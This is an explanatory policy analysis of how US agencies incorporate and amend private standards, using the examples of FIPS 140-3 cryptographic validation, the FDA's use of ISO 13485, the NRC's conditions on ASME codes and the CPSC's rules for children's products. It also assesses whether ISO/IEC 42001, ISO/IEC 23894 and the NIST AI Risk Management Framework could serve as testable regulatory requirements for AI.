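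Next, a laboratory tests the drive. It runs NIST's test inputs through the company's version of AES and sends the results to NIST's system, which checks them against the correct answers. The laboratory then follows the steps in ISO/IEC 24759 as NIST has modified them.

Schaffer (2020), in *FIPS 140-3 Derived Test Requirements (DTR)*, adds four items on "vendor affirmed" methods to the assertion on the approved mode. The vendor itself vouches that its implementation of these methods is correct, and must list them for the laboratory and in the public security policy. The tester must confirm that the list exists and that the documentation explains how each method conforms to the relevant standard. In its report, the laboratory must summarise the documents it relied on or describe its tests and their results, rather than simply answer yes or no.

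Finally, government reviewers examine the report and send the laboratory any questions. If satisfied, they issue a certificate and add the drive to a public database. The company can then sell the drive to agencies as a validated product.

An AI regulator could similarly cite an international standard for the general process of managing risk and keep its own list of required evaluations, which it would update as AI systems changed. The list would be harder to write than SP 800-140C because many AI risks still have no agreed measure.

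### The consultation and NIST's fallback

The 2015 consultation drew comments from 17 organisations and individuals. Eleven supported a revised standard, one opposed it and five were neutral. Eleven also thought that moving to the ISO/IEC text would neither make cryptography riskier to use nor reduce trust in it.

This is fairly weak evidence of broad support. Eight of the 17 were vendors of cryptographic modules and four were testing laboratories, so most already worked with the standard and many stood to gain from a single set of international requirements. The others were an industry association and four individuals. Researchers and small organisations had less reason to welcome the change, since they could read FIPS 140-2 for free but would have to buy the ISO/IEC texts.

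One commenter worried that the United States would have to accept whatever ISO/IEC decided in future. NIST replied that it would cite a specific version of the standard and continue to take part in the ISO/IEC working groups. It could also use its powers as a validation authority to make changes. If those measures were not enough, it could adopt a different standard or create a revised one "controlled by NIST".

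That fallback is credible because NIST wrote the earlier standards, still employs cryptographers and oversees a testing programme that could switch to a new standard. It would be slow, given how long FIPS 140-3 took. A regulator without comparable expertise could reserve the same right when adopting an AI standard, but might struggle to use it. NIST would be better placed than most because it could start from its AI Risk Management Framework.

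### Laboratories, reviewers and certificates

Vendors cannot certify their own modules. They hire an independent laboratory accredited by the National Voluntary Laboratory Accreditation Program, which NIST runs. The laboratory may test the module on its own premises or at the vendor's. It may also supervise while the vendor runs the tests, but it must then write the test plan, watch the tests directly and explain why it could not perform them itself. A module that fails one test under an assertion fails the whole assertion.

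Much of this work is reading documents. For a hardware module, Schaffer requires the vendor to identify the software each processor runs and the other hardware it connects to. The tester must then check a diagram of the module, including whether every connecting line is labelled with the kind of information it carries. Auditors of AI management systems also work largely from documents, but a laboratory has the finished product and can compare the documents with it.

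NIST's changes to the tests are fairly short. SP 800-140 has 23 pages, while the table of contents of ISO/IEC 24759 lists pages up to 135. Most of the changes in the opening sections of SP 800-140 add or extend evidence or test steps and leave the rest of the ISO/IEC procedure in place.

The laboratory sends its results to the Cryptographic Module Validation Program, which NIST and the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security run together. The programme began in 1995, and federal agencies in both countries accept its certificates. Its staff review each report before issuing a certificate. This second check matters because the vendor pays the laboratory and both would like the module to pass.

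*Automation of the NIST Cryptographic Module Validation Program* (Celi, Calis and colleagues, 2026) reports that many private companies and foreign government organisations also insist on validated products. The certificates therefore affect a much larger market than the one in which FIPS 140-3 is binding.

FIPS 140-3 warns that conformance "is not sufficient to ensure that a particular module is secure", and ISO/IEC 19790 carries much the same warning. The operator has to make sure that the module protects the information well enough and that the information's owner accepts any remaining risk. A validated module can be part of a badly designed system, or an employee can give away the password. This caveat applies with more force to an audit of how a company manages AI risk than to a product that a laboratory has tested against hundreds of detailed requirements.

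### The queue

The government's review has become a bottleneck. On 30 November 2026, 181 modules were waiting at some stage of it. NIST published the status of 172 of them:

| Stage | Modules |
|---|---|
| Under review | 69 |
| Laboratory answering reviewers' comments | 52 |
| Programme considering the answers | 19 |
| Waiting for review to begin | 13 |
| Waiting for the laboratory to resubmit | 13 |
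| Payment of NIST's fee | 3 |
| Final steps before a certificate | 3 |

Of the 172, 88 were waiting for the programme, which was either reviewing them or considering answers to its comments. Another 65 were waiting for a laboratory to answer comments or resubmit, and the laboratory may itself have been waiting for the vendor. Hiring more government reviewers would therefore address only part of the delay.

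The list also gives the date each module entered its current stage. Half of the modules under review had been in that stage for 35 days or less, and none for much more than four months. Some modules in other stages had waited much longer. An SK hynix storage device had been waiting for review since August 2025, and a Cisco router had been with its laboratory since January 2026. These figures understate the total time, because each covers only one of several stages and the laboratory has to test a module before submitting it.

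The queue has recently shrunk by 17% in less than four months, to 217 modules on 10 August 2026, according to sec-certs' *FIPS 140 MIP snapshot* (2026). The two lists do not show whether it shrank because the programme worked faster, vendors withdrew products or fewer new ones arrived.

Celi and colleagues report that in recent years testing and validation together could take up to two years. They attribute this to a shortage of staff, incomplete submissions and unclear documentation. Meanwhile, software makers release new versions every few weeks or months. An agency limited to validated cryptography can end up with an older version of a product or fewer products to choose from.

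NIST had earlier tried to reduce the backlog by reviewing modules less rigorously. atsec's *The NCCoE’s Automation of the CMVP* (2024) describes the interim certificates NIST issued, valid for only two years, to modules that would otherwise have waited months or possibly years. In atsec's view, these certificates did not fully achieve the purpose of requiring certification.

### Automating the review

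NIST is now trying to shorten the process without reducing the checks. It is working with eleven outside organisations, including testing laboratories and large vendors such as Apple, Cisco and Microsoft. These companies know where the process goes wrong, but they have a direct interest in faster approval. A demonstration server was running by May 2025, according to atsec's *Updates on the ACMVP at ICMC 2026*. In April 2026, NIST published a draft guide by Celi and colleagues and invited comments until 1 June. It is adding the new tools to the live programme this year.

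Under the new system, a laboratory sends the programme's server a structured description of the module, and the server returns the test requirements that apply to a module of that type and security level. Previously, the reviewer had to decide which requirements applied. The laboratory then submits its evidence, either all at once or one requirement at a time, and the server immediately checks whether anything is missing or in the wrong format. The laboratory also supplies the contents of the security policy in sections, and the programme's software inserts them into a standard template.

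This deals with incomplete and unclear submissions more directly than with the shortage of staff. Reviewers should receive better reports and spend less time asking for missing information, but they will still have to judge the evidence. Celi and colleagues still want a human reviewer to check that a submission makes sense as a whole, for example that nobody has submitted a network switch as a software module.

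FIPS 140-3 validation is easier to automate because ISO/IEC 24759 already divides the requirements into numbered assertions and specifies the evidence needed for each. To process AI audits this way, a regulator would first have to divide a standard such as ISO/IEC 42001 similarly. It could then automate checks for missing records fairly easily, but an organization with complete records could still have made poor decisions about risk.

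The project has so far focused on modules seeking their first certificate. Celi and colleagues defer changes to validated products, such as fixes for newly discovered vulnerabilities, until later phases. A regulator of AI would need to address such changes early, because developers often update systems already in use and an update can change how a system behaves.

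## How US regulators bind companies to an amended private standard

FIPS 140-3 affects companies mainly because they want to sell encryption products to federal agencies. Other US regulators apply amended private standards to companies directly. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) does so for medical devices, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) for power reactors, and the Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) for cribs, bassinets and other products for small children. A company that does not meet one of these standards breaks federal law, whether or not it does business with the government.

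### From private standard to federal regulation

A regulator needs a statute that lets it make rules for the companies concerned. The 1995 Act's preference for private standards governs only how agencies use the powers they already have, so it does not supply this power. An agency that has the power must normally publish a proposed rule, invite comments and respond to the significant ones when it issues the final rule.

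Agencies must publish their rules in the Federal Register, but a rule that only names an outside document leaves most of its content unpublished. Congress addressed this in section 552(a) of title 5 of the U.S. Code. As quoted in the Code of Federal Regulations (2018), the official collection of agencies' permanent rules, the section treats material "reasonably available to the class of persons affected thereby" as published if a rule incorporates it by reference and the Director of the Federal Register approves.

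The Director approves a reference in two stages, under the Code of Federal Regulations section *When will the Director approve a publication?* An agency proposing a rule must summarise the standard and discuss how people can obtain it. If the agency does both, the Director informally approves the reference. If not, the Director returns the document. The agency must request formal approval at least 20 working days before it submits the final rule for publication, and must put a copy of the standard on file. Once the agency has met all the requirements, the Director has 20 working days to reply.

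Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Incorporation by Reference*, the Director of the Federal Register checks that a publication is complete, organised and available to the people it affects. The Director is not required to judge whether it is technically sound, which remains the agency's job. The publication does not have to be free. In *Incorporation by Reference* (2014), the Office of the Federal Register rejected a petition for free online access because it considered this beyond its statutory power.

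The Director also assumes that an agency's own publications do not qualify, presumably because the agency could print the text in its rule. This assumption would not stop a regulator from incorporating NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, since NIST is a different agency.

Approval to incorporate a standard by reference covers only one edition. To adopt a later one, the agency must publish a notice, amend the Code of Federal Regulations, file the new text and notify the Director of the Federal Register. FIPS 140-3 can cite NIST's SP 800-140 series without dates, but a regulator that uses incorporation by reference must name the edition. If a private body controlled the later editions, an undated reference could also conflict with constitutional limits on delegating government power.

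The final rule must contain specific wording, which the Code of Federal Regulations lists under *What is the proper language of incorporation?* (1982). It must:

- use the words "incorporated by reference";
- give the standard's title, date, edition, author, publisher and identification number;
- tell the reader that the standard is a requirement;
- state where people can examine and obtain copies;
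- refer to section 552(a).

The FDA, the NRC and the CPSC each use two parts of a rule to adopt private standards. One part identifies the documents, and the other requires companies to comply with them and makes any changes. A rule on ISO/IEC 42001 could do the same, identifying the December 2023 edition in the first part and making the regulator's changes in the second.

### The FDA and ISO 13485

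ISO 13485 is an international quality management standard for medical device makers. It covers areas such as design, production, record-keeping and complaints. Like ISO/IEC 42001, it is a management system standard, so the FDA's use of it is the closest of the three precedents for a binding AI management standard.

The FDA used to write its own quality requirements for medical devices, under a provision of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act that lets it regulate how companies manufacture them. FDA's *Medical Devices Quality System Regulation Amendments* (2024) replaced most of these requirements with the 2016 edition of ISO 13485. The agency chose the standard mainly because regulators elsewhere already used it. Companies had two years to prepare before the new rule took effect on 2 February 2026, according to Greenlight Guru's *21 CFR Part 820*, a guide from a company that sells quality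 management software. Thirteen subparts of the regulation, which used to contain the FDA's requirements on subjects such as design and purchasing, are now empty.

Section 820.10 of the Code of Federal Regulations' *Quality Management System Regulation* (2024) sets out the main duty. A manufacturer must document "a quality management system that complies with the applicable requirements of ISO 13485" and meet the FDA's additional requirements. Another section requires the company to "establish and maintain" a system appropriate to its devices, so documenting a system without following it would not be enough.

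The FDA changed the standard in several ways:

| Subject | Clause of ISO 13485 | FDA's change |
|---|---|---|
| Terms such as "medical device" and "labelling" | Definitions | US statutory definitions replace them |
| "Safety and performance" | 0.1 | Means "safety and effectiveness" |
| Identifying devices | 7.5.8 | Company must have a system for giving devices a unique identifier under FDA rules |
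| Tracing devices | 7.5.9.1 | Company must follow FDA tracking rules where they apply |
| Reporting to regulators | 8.2.3 | Company must notify the FDA of complaints that meet its criteria |
| Advisory notices | 7.2.3, 8.2.3 and 8.3.3 | Company must follow FDA rules on corrections and removals |
| Design and development | 7.3 | Applies to medium-risk and high-risk devices, but only to some low-risk ones |
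| Tracing implants | 7.5.9.2 | Extends to devices that support or sustain life |
| Complaints | 8.2.2 | Records must include seven specified items |
| Servicing | 7.5.4 | Records must include six specified items |
| Labels and packaging | 7.5.1 | Company must check them for accuracy before release and prevent mix-ups |

The changes to definitions can have large effects. "Performance" could be a weaker test than "effectiveness", because a device may perform as its maker intended without doing much for the patient. The FDA therefore added that the phrase "safety and performance" does not relieve a manufacturer of its duty to provide reasonable assurance of safety and effectiveness. A regulator adopting an AI standard would need to check the standard's vocabulary as carefully, because terms such as "risk" and "AI system" may have a different meaning in a statute.

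The FDA also included a general rule that the Act and its regulations prevail over any clause of ISO 13485 that contradicts them. This protects the FDA against contradictions it missed when it adopted the standard, but companies may have to find those contradictions themselves.

Several of the other changes fill in details that an international standard could not contain. For example, ISO 13485 has a clause on reporting to regulatory authorities, but each country decides which events companies must report, so the FDA linked the clause to its existing reporting rules. This arrangement resembles the replaceable annexes of ISO/IEC 19790, although the FDA mostly added to ISO 13485 rather than replacing its requirements.

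The additions on record-keeping make the standard easier to enforce. For complaints that a company investigates or must report, the record must contain:

1. the name of the device;
2. the date the complaint arrived;
3. any identification number or code;
4. the complainant's name, address and phone number;
5. the details of the complaint;
6. any corrective action;
7. any reply to the complainant.

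A company may skip an investigation if it has already investigated a similar complaint, but it must record why. An inspector can quickly see whether a record has a date and a device number, but needs more expertise to judge whether two complaints were similar. A regulator could specify the contents of AI incident records in the same way without rewriting a standard's approach to risk, but it would have the same difficulty judging the decisions documented in them.

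#### Which companies the rule covers

The regulation applies to companies that make finished devices, including foreign companies that export to the United States. It also covers businesses that sterilise, relabel or install devices for others, and those that write device specifications. Each company has to meet only the requirements that apply to its own operations.

Component makers are exempt, although the FDA encourages them to consider the rule. The definition of a component includes software, so a company that supplies an AI model for someone else's device would seem to fall outside the regulation. The device manufacturer would then be responsible for a model it did not build and may know little about. A similar exemption in a general AI rule would exclude the developers of the most widely used models whenever other companies built the final products.

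Software can also bring a device under stricter rules. Most devices in class I, the FDA's lowest risk class, are exempt from the clause on design and development. The exceptions are devices "automated with computer software" and five listed types, which include surgeons' gloves and protective restraints.

#### Changes, exceptions and inspections

Only the FDA can change the version of ISO 13485 that binds US manufacturers. A manufacturer can petition for an exemption or variance. The FDA can also grant a variance on its own initiative if patients need a device that would probably be in short supply otherwise. Federal agencies can no longer get similar exemptions or variances from FIPS.

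Failure to meet any applicable requirement "renders a device adulterated" under the Act. The FDA can then act against the device and the person responsible, and can refuse entry to an imported device. A device that works perfectly still counts as adulterated if its manufacturer did not follow the required procedures. This gives a management standard considerable force, because the government can act without waiting for a faulty product or proving that anyone was harmed.

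FDA investigators inspect manufacturers and examine their records. Many device companies also pay private auditors to certify them to ISO 13485, but the regulation does not require a certificate or exempt certified companies from inspection. The FDA has adopted a private standard but still decides whether a company meets it. To do the same for AI, a regulator would need inspectors who understand both the standard and the technology.

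The precedent has limits. The rule took effect only in February 2026, so there is little evidence yet of how the ISO text works as US law. In addition to the management requirements, the statute requires devices to be safe and effective, and the FDA reviews many of them before they go on sale. An AI regulator that adopted ISO/IEC 42001 without a comparable test of the product would rely on the standard much more than the FDA relies on ISO 13485.

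### The NRC and the ASME codes

The American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) publishes a Boiler and Pressure Vessel Code, parts of which cover the design, construction and inspection of nuclear plant components. Its Operation and Maintenance Code covers the testing of components in service. The NRC has made parts of ASME's codes mandatory for decades, under its powers to license and regulate reactors.

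Under section 50.55a of title 10 of the Code of Federal Regulations, *Codes and standards*, the systems and components of water-cooled power reactors "must meet the requirements of the ASME BPV Code and the ASME ...", but only as the NRC specifies in the section's later paragraphs. These contain a long list of conditions, many of which apply only to certain editions of the codes.

The list of editions is also long, with 89 editions and addenda from 1963 to 2021 for the part of the code on construction alone. Companies built the country's reactors at different times to different versions of the code, so the NRC cannot simply replace an old edition with a new one. AI systems have much shorter lives than reactors, but a regulator might still need to decide whether an older system could keep following the edition in force when its developer released it.

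#### How the NRC decides on conditions

When the NRC proposed adopting the 2023 edition of ASME's Boiler and Pressure Vessel Code (Federal Register, 2026), it explained how it reviews the text. NRC staff sit on ASME's committees and take part in the technical debates. They then discuss the new provisions with other NRC experts, and NRC management approves a position on each provision as part of the rulemaking.

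ASME's committees do not always agree with the NRC's representatives. When the agency has a "significant technical or regulatory concern" about an approved provision, it attaches a condition. Conditions usually make the code safer or deal with a regulatory matter that ASME did not consider. They can also relax a requirement that research or experience has shown to be stricter than necessary. Since 1999 the NRC has required its staff to identify and justify each part of a standard that a rule does not adopt, which is much more detail than the 1995 Act requires.

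Some conditions forbid companies from using a provision, such as certain design rules for small welds. One requires an engineer who certifies work under the code to hold a professional registration, even though the code allows an alternative. Another specifies what inspectors must look for when they examine bolts, including cracks, voids and tool marks. The NRC also makes some optional material mandatory, as NIST did with POSIX. For example, a company that uses the code's rules on repairs to certain components must follow all of an appendix that ASME labels "nonmandatory".

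In the late 1990s ASME allowed inspectors who examine components with methods such as ultrasound to renew their certification every five years instead of every three. The NRC had limited confidence in the inspectors' qualifications, so in 2002 it imposed a condition that kept the three-year interval. In August 2024 ASME wrote to the NRC and argued that annual hands-on practice now maintained inspectors' skills, citing experience with five-year intervals abroad and in other industries. The NRC agreed and proposed to drop the condition.

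The same proposal would add conditions where the NRC thinks the 2023 edition has become too lenient. ASME decided that plant owners no longer had to keep radiographic film once it had deteriorated too far to be useful. The NRC proposed requiring owners to copy the film before then, for example by scanning it, and keep the copy. ASME also lifted its ban on mechanical clamps for some of the most safety-critical pipes, but the NRC proposed keeping the ban for pipes in the highest safety class.

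To make these decisions, the NRC needs engineers who can follow the argument about each provision. An agency that joined an AI standards committee only after the committee had finished its work would find it much harder to write a useful list of conditions.

#### Quality management at nuclear plants

The NRC treats NQA-1, ASME's quality assurance standard for nuclear facilities, more cautiously than the FDA treats ISO 13485. The NRC's regulation allows companies to use NQA-1 for work under the construction and inspection codes, but only together with a quality assurance programme that meets the NRC's own requirements. A company's commitments in that programme still apply where ASME's texts do not cover them.

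The FDA removed most of its own quality requirements and made the international standard the core of its rule, whereas the NRC kept its own requirements as the core and lets companies add the private standard. An AI regulator with doubts about ISO/IEC 42001 could follow the NRC's approach, but it would first have to write basic requirements of its own. Companies would then have to reconcile two sets of requirements, a problem the FDA largely avoided.

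#### Updates, alternatives and enforcement

Adopting each edition through a full rulemaking takes time. ASME publishes a new edition of the Boiler and Pressure Vessel Code every two years. The NRC added the 2021 edition to its regulations in August 2024 and did not propose to adopt the 2023 edition until February 2026. It estimated that the proposal would bring industry and the agency combined net savings of $9.5 million to $11.7 million, depending on how it discounted future savings.

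Under a fixed reference, even corrections to a standard do not automatically become part of the legal text. ASME posts errata to its codes online, and the NRC advises companies to watch for them because a company may have to ask the agency for permission to follow the corrected version.

The NRC can adopt some changes more quickly. ASME issues "code cases", which are optional alternatives to particular requirements, and the NRC lists those it accepts in its own regulatory guides. It then incorporates the guides by reference, despite the general presumption against an agency incorporating its own publications. Since January 2026, a separate guide has listed uncontroversial code cases that need no conditions. The NRC can adopt these through a direct final rule, which takes effect without a prior proposal unless someone objects for good reason.

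A company can also ask the NRC to approve a different method for its plant. The agency has proposed allowing such requests for more of the requirements in section 50.55a, according to the American Nuclear Society's *A closer look at the NRC's reactor licensing revamp*. This would let companies depart from the code without a formal exemption, but the NRC would still have to approve each request.

The Code of Federal Regulations (2016) makes the applicable requirements of section 50.55a conditions of every operating licence for a power reactor. A company that violates the amended standard therefore also violates its licence. In *NRC Unveils Plans to Streamline Reactor Reviews with DOE/DOW Data* (2026), the NRC describes its role as issuing licences, carrying out inspections and enforcing regulations. A regulator needs such a licensing system to use a private standard in this way. The NRC can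 supervise a few dozen plant sites much more closely than a regulator could supervise thousands of companies that develop or use AI.

### The CPSC and standards for children's products

Congress gave the CPSC less freedom than the FDA or the NRC. Section 104 of the Consumer Product Safety Improvement Act of 2008 requires the CPSC to assess private standards for durable infant and toddler products and to adopt mandatory ones. Each mandatory standard must be "substantially the same as" the private standard or "more stringent than" it. The CPSC can choose a stricter standard only if it determines that doing so would further reduce the risk of injury. Unlike the NRC, it cannot relax a requirement it considers excessive.

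#### A rule for crib mattresses

The CPSC's first mandatory standard for crib mattresses, issued in 2022, incorporated ASTM F2933-21 with six modifications. Three added tests or requirements to prevent suffocation, entrapment and cuts, and the fourth extended existing requirements to more mattresses. The fifth improved warnings and instructions, and the sixth replaced references to other ASTM standards with references to the corresponding federal rules.

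ASTM published a new edition of its crib mattress standard in October 2025. The Consumer Product Safety Commission's *Safety Standard for Crib Mattresses* (2026) adopted it with the words "each crib mattress must comply with all applicable provisions of ASTM F2933-25", followed by a list of exceptions. The first exception requires companies to disregard ASTM's section on the size of full-size mattresses and "comply with the following" instead. The regulation gives the replacement text with ASTM's section numbers, so that manufacturers can see exactly where it fits.

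The replacement text deals with gaps at the corners of a crib. A fitted sheet that has shrunk in the wash can compress a mattress and open up a gap in which a baby could become trapped. The CPSC therefore requires laboratories to test a full-size mattress as follows:

1. Wash a fitted cotton sheet in water of at least 50 °C and dry it on the highest setting, at least twice.
2. Put the sheet on the mattress, with each edge wrapped fully underneath.
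3. Place the mattress against the test walls and measure the shortest gap between it and the position of the crib's corner.
4. Turn the mattress through 180 degrees and measure the gap at the opposite corner.

Neither gap may exceed 3.15 inches (80 mm). The CPSC identified a specific way the product could cause injury, designed a test for it and set a limit. A regulator could amend an AI standard this precisely only if it had a similarly clear account of how a system causes harm.

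#### How ASTM adopted the government's changes

After 2022, CPSC staff worked with ASTM's committee to bring the agency's rule and the private standard closer together. ASTM's new edition includes versions of three of the CPSC's six modifications: the firmness test, the test for broken springs, and the warnings and instructions. The CPSC removed these from its list and kept the other three.

ASTM adopted the CPSC's firmness test, which was based on an Australian and New Zealand standard, with changes that made the results more consistent. For example, it told laboratories to flatten loose fabric before testing and excluded the outermost half-inch of the mattress, where many modern designs are hard to test reliably. The CPSC concluded that the changes improved safety. The 2001 POSIX standard similarly adopted restrictions from FIPS 151-2, but the crib mattress committee also refined the government's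 text.

#### Automatic updates

Section 104 also requires a standards body to notify the CPSC when it revises a standard that the CPSC has adopted. The CPSC then has 90 days to reject the revision, which it can do only if it determines that the revision does not improve the product's safety. Otherwise the revision becomes mandatory 180 days after the notification, unless the CPSC sets a later date.

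The CPSC was notified of the revised crib mattress standard on 4 November 2025. It asked for public comments on 3 December and received four. It did not reject the revision by the deadline in early February 2026, and on 12 February it published a direct final rule effective 3 May, 180 days after the notification. By contrast, the NRC took more than three years to adopt the 2021 edition of ASME's code.

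This procedure comes close to an open reference, but the Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) still amends the Code of Federal Regulations to name each new edition. The statute makes the revision binding, and the amendment keeps the published rule accurate. The CPSC used the same procedure for safety gates in April (CPSC, 2026) and for toddler beds in May (CPSC, 2026).

The Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) sometimes rejects a revision. According to its *Safety Standard for Bassinets and Cradles* (2025), ASTM revised its bassinet standard five times after the CPSC adopted the 2013 edition, but notified the agency only of the fifth revision, in 2022. The CPSC decided that this version did not improve safety and kept its modified 2013 text. Its staff then worked with ASTM's committee on stronger requirements. ASTM's 2025 edition required the sides of a bassinet to remain at least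 7.5 inches high under load and limited the head-to-toe slope of the sleeping surface to 10 degrees. The CPSC allowed that edition to become mandatory from 21 February 2026.

The power to reject a revision therefore gave the CPSC some influence over the next one. But in the meantime the mandatory text remained more than a decade old, and the system depended on ASTM to notify the agency of changes.

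Automatic updates also leave the public with little influence. The CPSC reasoned that comments on the crib mattress rule could not lead to substantive changes, because the new edition would take effect even if the agency did nothing. During the bassinet update, one commenter pointed out an inaccuracy in the electrical requirements. The CPSC's staff replied that the inaccuracy did not reduce safety enough to prevent adoption and that ASTM could correct it in a future revision.

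An AI regulator might find this procedure attractive because it keeps rules current without a full rulemaking each time. But it would also give the standards body considerable power, and 90 days is a short time to assess a complex document. The CPSC can compare two tests of mattress firmness and decide which is better. If a new edition of an AI management standard replaced one internal review requirement with another, the regulator could find it hard to determine whether safety had improved. Under the CPSC's rule, the new edition would then take effect by default.

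#### Testing and state law

Manufacturers and importers must certify that their children's products comply, based on tests of enough samples by an independent laboratory that the CPSC has accepted. The government does not review each report before the product goes on sale. This avoids a queue like the one for cryptographic modules, but it also means that families start using products before anyone in government has checked the laboratory's work.

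When a standard changes only slightly, laboratories can continue under their existing accreditation. The CPSC found that the revised crib mattress standard required one new piece of equipment (a simple rigid bar) and some adjustments to another, so it considered the laboratories it had already accepted capable of running the revised tests.

A mandatory CPSC standard also bars states from keeping their own requirements for the same risk unless they are identical to the federal one, although a state can apply for an exemption. If Congress included a similar provision in an AI statute, a standard drafted mostly by private experts could displace stricter state rules. The choice of standard, and the regulator's power to strengthen it, would then matter even more.

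### Comparison with FIPS

| | FIPS | FDA | NRC | CPSC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | Computer security statutes and approval by the Secretary of Commerce | Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act | Powers to license and regulate reactors | Section 104 of the 2008 Act |
| Who must comply | Federal agencies, including for systems that contractors run for them | Makers of finished medical devices | Reactor licensees and applicants | Makers and importers of children's products |
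| Form of change | Narrower options, added limits or replacement annexes | Replacement definitions, links to FDA rules and extra records | Conditions on particular provisions and editions | Stricter replacement text |
| Enforcement | Agencies' legal duty to comply; laboratory tests and government certificates for cryptography | FDA inspections and action against "adulterated" devices | Licence conditions and NRC inspections | Independent laboratory tests and company certificates |

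The methods of changing a standard are similar enough that a regulator could borrow from any of these columns, but it would need its own legal basis. A company whose AI software counts as a finished medical device must already comply with the FDA's version of ISO 13485, because Congress gave the FDA authority over such devices. To impose ISO/IEC 42001 on AI companies in general, a US regulator would need a statute that covered them.

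## What AI risk management standards require and whether conformity can be tested

A regulator with such a statute would next have to choose a document to incorporate. The main candidates are ISO/IEC 42001, ISO/IEC 23894 and NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, which has a supplement on generative AI. The experience of FIPS and of the three US regulators suggests four tests for each document:

- Does it use mandatory wording?
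- Would two assessors reach the same verdict on the same company?
- Does it set a level of acceptable risk?
- Does it leave a place for a regulator to fill in its own values, as ISO/IEC 19790 does for cryptography?

### What ISO/IEC 42001 requires

SC 42, the joint ISO and IEC committee on AI, wrote ISO/IEC 42001, *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Management system* (2023). India adopted this first edition without deviations as the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Information Technology — Artificial Intelligence — Management System* (2024). European standards bodies adopted the same text in 2026, although they wrote a separate standard, EN 18286, for the EU AI Act.

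The requirements are in clauses 4 to 10:

| Clause | What the organisation must do |
|---|---|
| 4. Context | Consider what its AI systems are for, determine its own role and who has an interest in them, and decide which activities the management system covers |
| 5. Leadership | Adopt an AI policy and assign responsibilities |
| 6. Planning | Set risk criteria and objectives, and define how it will assess risks, treat them and assess impacts on people |
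| 7. Support | Provide resources, competent staff and controlled records |
| 8. Operation | Carry out the assessments and the treatment it planned |
| 9. Performance evaluation | Monitor results, audit itself and have top management review the system |
| 10. Improvement | Correct failures and deal with their causes |

Clause 6 matters most to a regulator. It requires an organisation to:

1. set criteria that separate acceptable risks from unacceptable ones;
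2. identify the risks that bear on its AI objectives;
3. assess the consequences for itself, for individuals and for societies, and the likelihood where applicable;
4. determine the level of each risk, compare it with the criteria and decide which risks to treat first;
5. choose treatments and the controls they need;
6. check those controls against the list in Annex A, in case it has overlooked any;
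7. write a statement of applicability, which lists the necessary controls and gives reasons for including or excluding each one;
8. have designated managers approve the treatment plan and accept the risk that remains.

The organisation must also assess how each system could affect individuals and societies, including through foreseeable misuse, and consider the results in its risk assessment. But it decides which outsiders, if any, may see the results. It also chooses how often to repeat the assessments, because clause 8 requires them only "at planned intervals" or when significant changes are proposed.

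Annex A lists 38 controls in nine groups:

| Group | Controls | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Policies | 3 | Review the AI policy at planned intervals |
| Internal organisation | 2 | Set up a process for reporting concerns |
| Resources | 5 | Document the data a system uses |
| Impact assessment | 4 | Assess effects on individuals throughout a system's life |
| System life cycle | 9 | Define how to verify and validate a system |
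| Data | 5 | Record where data came from |
| Information for interested parties | 4 | Let outsiders report harm |
| Use of AI systems | 3 | Use a system only as intended |
| Suppliers and customers | 3 | Divide responsibilities among the companies involved |

ISO and IEC label this annex "normative", which usually means binding, but an organisation can exclude a control that its own risk assessment found unnecessary. An organisation that assesses its risks superficially can therefore justify a short list of controls.

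Annex B gives advice on carrying out each control, and an organisation can depart from it without giving reasons. On testing, it suggests that organisations define release criteria and acceptable error rates. When a system misses its targets, the organisation should "reconsider or manage the deficiencies", which it can do and still release the system.

### ISO/IEC 23894 and the NIST framework

ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Guidance on risk management* (2023) came out ten months before ISO/IEC 42001. It applies ISO 31000, ISO's general risk management guidelines, to AI, and ANSI's *ISO/IEC 23894:2023* explains that organisations should use it together with ISO 31000. ISO 31000 follows much the same steps as clause 6. According to iTeh Standards' *EN ISO/IEC 23894:2024* (2024), the AI document mirrors the structure of ISO 31000 and adds AI-specific considerations.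 IEC (2023) describes it as guidance any organisation can customise.

NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023) divides the work into four functions:

- Govern covers policies, responsibilities and the organisation's culture.
- Map establishes what a system is for and whom it could affect.
- Measure covers tests, metrics and monitoring.
- Manage covers setting priorities and responding to risks.

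NIST divides the functions into 72 subcategories, each a short description of a desired result. Map 1.5, for instance, reads "Organizational risk tolerances are determined and documented." An organisation may apply all or only some of them, and NIST warns that they are not a checklist.

The supplement, NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024), applies the framework to generative AI, which produces text, images and other content. It defines twelve risks and suggests actions for managing them. The risks include easier access to chemical and biological weapons, false content stated with confidence, leaks of personal data and help with cyberattacks. NIST included only risks for which there was evidence in 2024 and left out speculative risks from future systems. It reported that research at the time had found that language models gave minimal help in planning biological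 attacks beyond what a search engine offered. Developers have since released much more capable models.

NIST is revising the framework, according to its web page *AI Risk Management Framework*. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the White House told NIST to remove references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change, according to NIST's *Executive Summary* (2023). One of the six categories under Govern is about diversity, equity, inclusion and accessibility, so the revision could remove or rewrite it. A regulator citing the framework now would have to cite version 1.0 and expect to amend the rule soon.

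The same policy could affect an American version of ISO/IEC 42001. Clause 4 requires every organisation to determine whether climate change is relevant to its management system, and the current administration would probably want to remove that requirement.

### How the documents perform on the four tests

| Test | ISO/IEC 42001 | ISO/IEC 23894 | NIST framework and supplement | ISO/IEC 19790 and 24759, for comparison |
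|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mandatory wording | Yes in clauses 4 to 10, but organisations choose their controls | No | No | Yes |
| Same verdict from two assessors | Likely on whether records exist, less likely on whether decisions were sound | No pass or fail | No pass or fail | Likely for most test steps |
| Level of acceptable risk | Organisation decides | Organisation decides | Organisation decides | Four security levels |
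| Place for a regulator's values | No | No | Not formally, though a profile comes close | Yes, in the annexes |

Only ISO/IEC 42001 consistently states requirements, using "shall". A regulator could turn the other documents' advice into duties, much as the NRC made an ASME appendix mandatory, but people who write advice have less reason to make it precise. For example, one NIST subcategory calls for policies that foster a "safety-first mindset", and if this became a duty, an inspector would find it hard to prove that a company had breached it.

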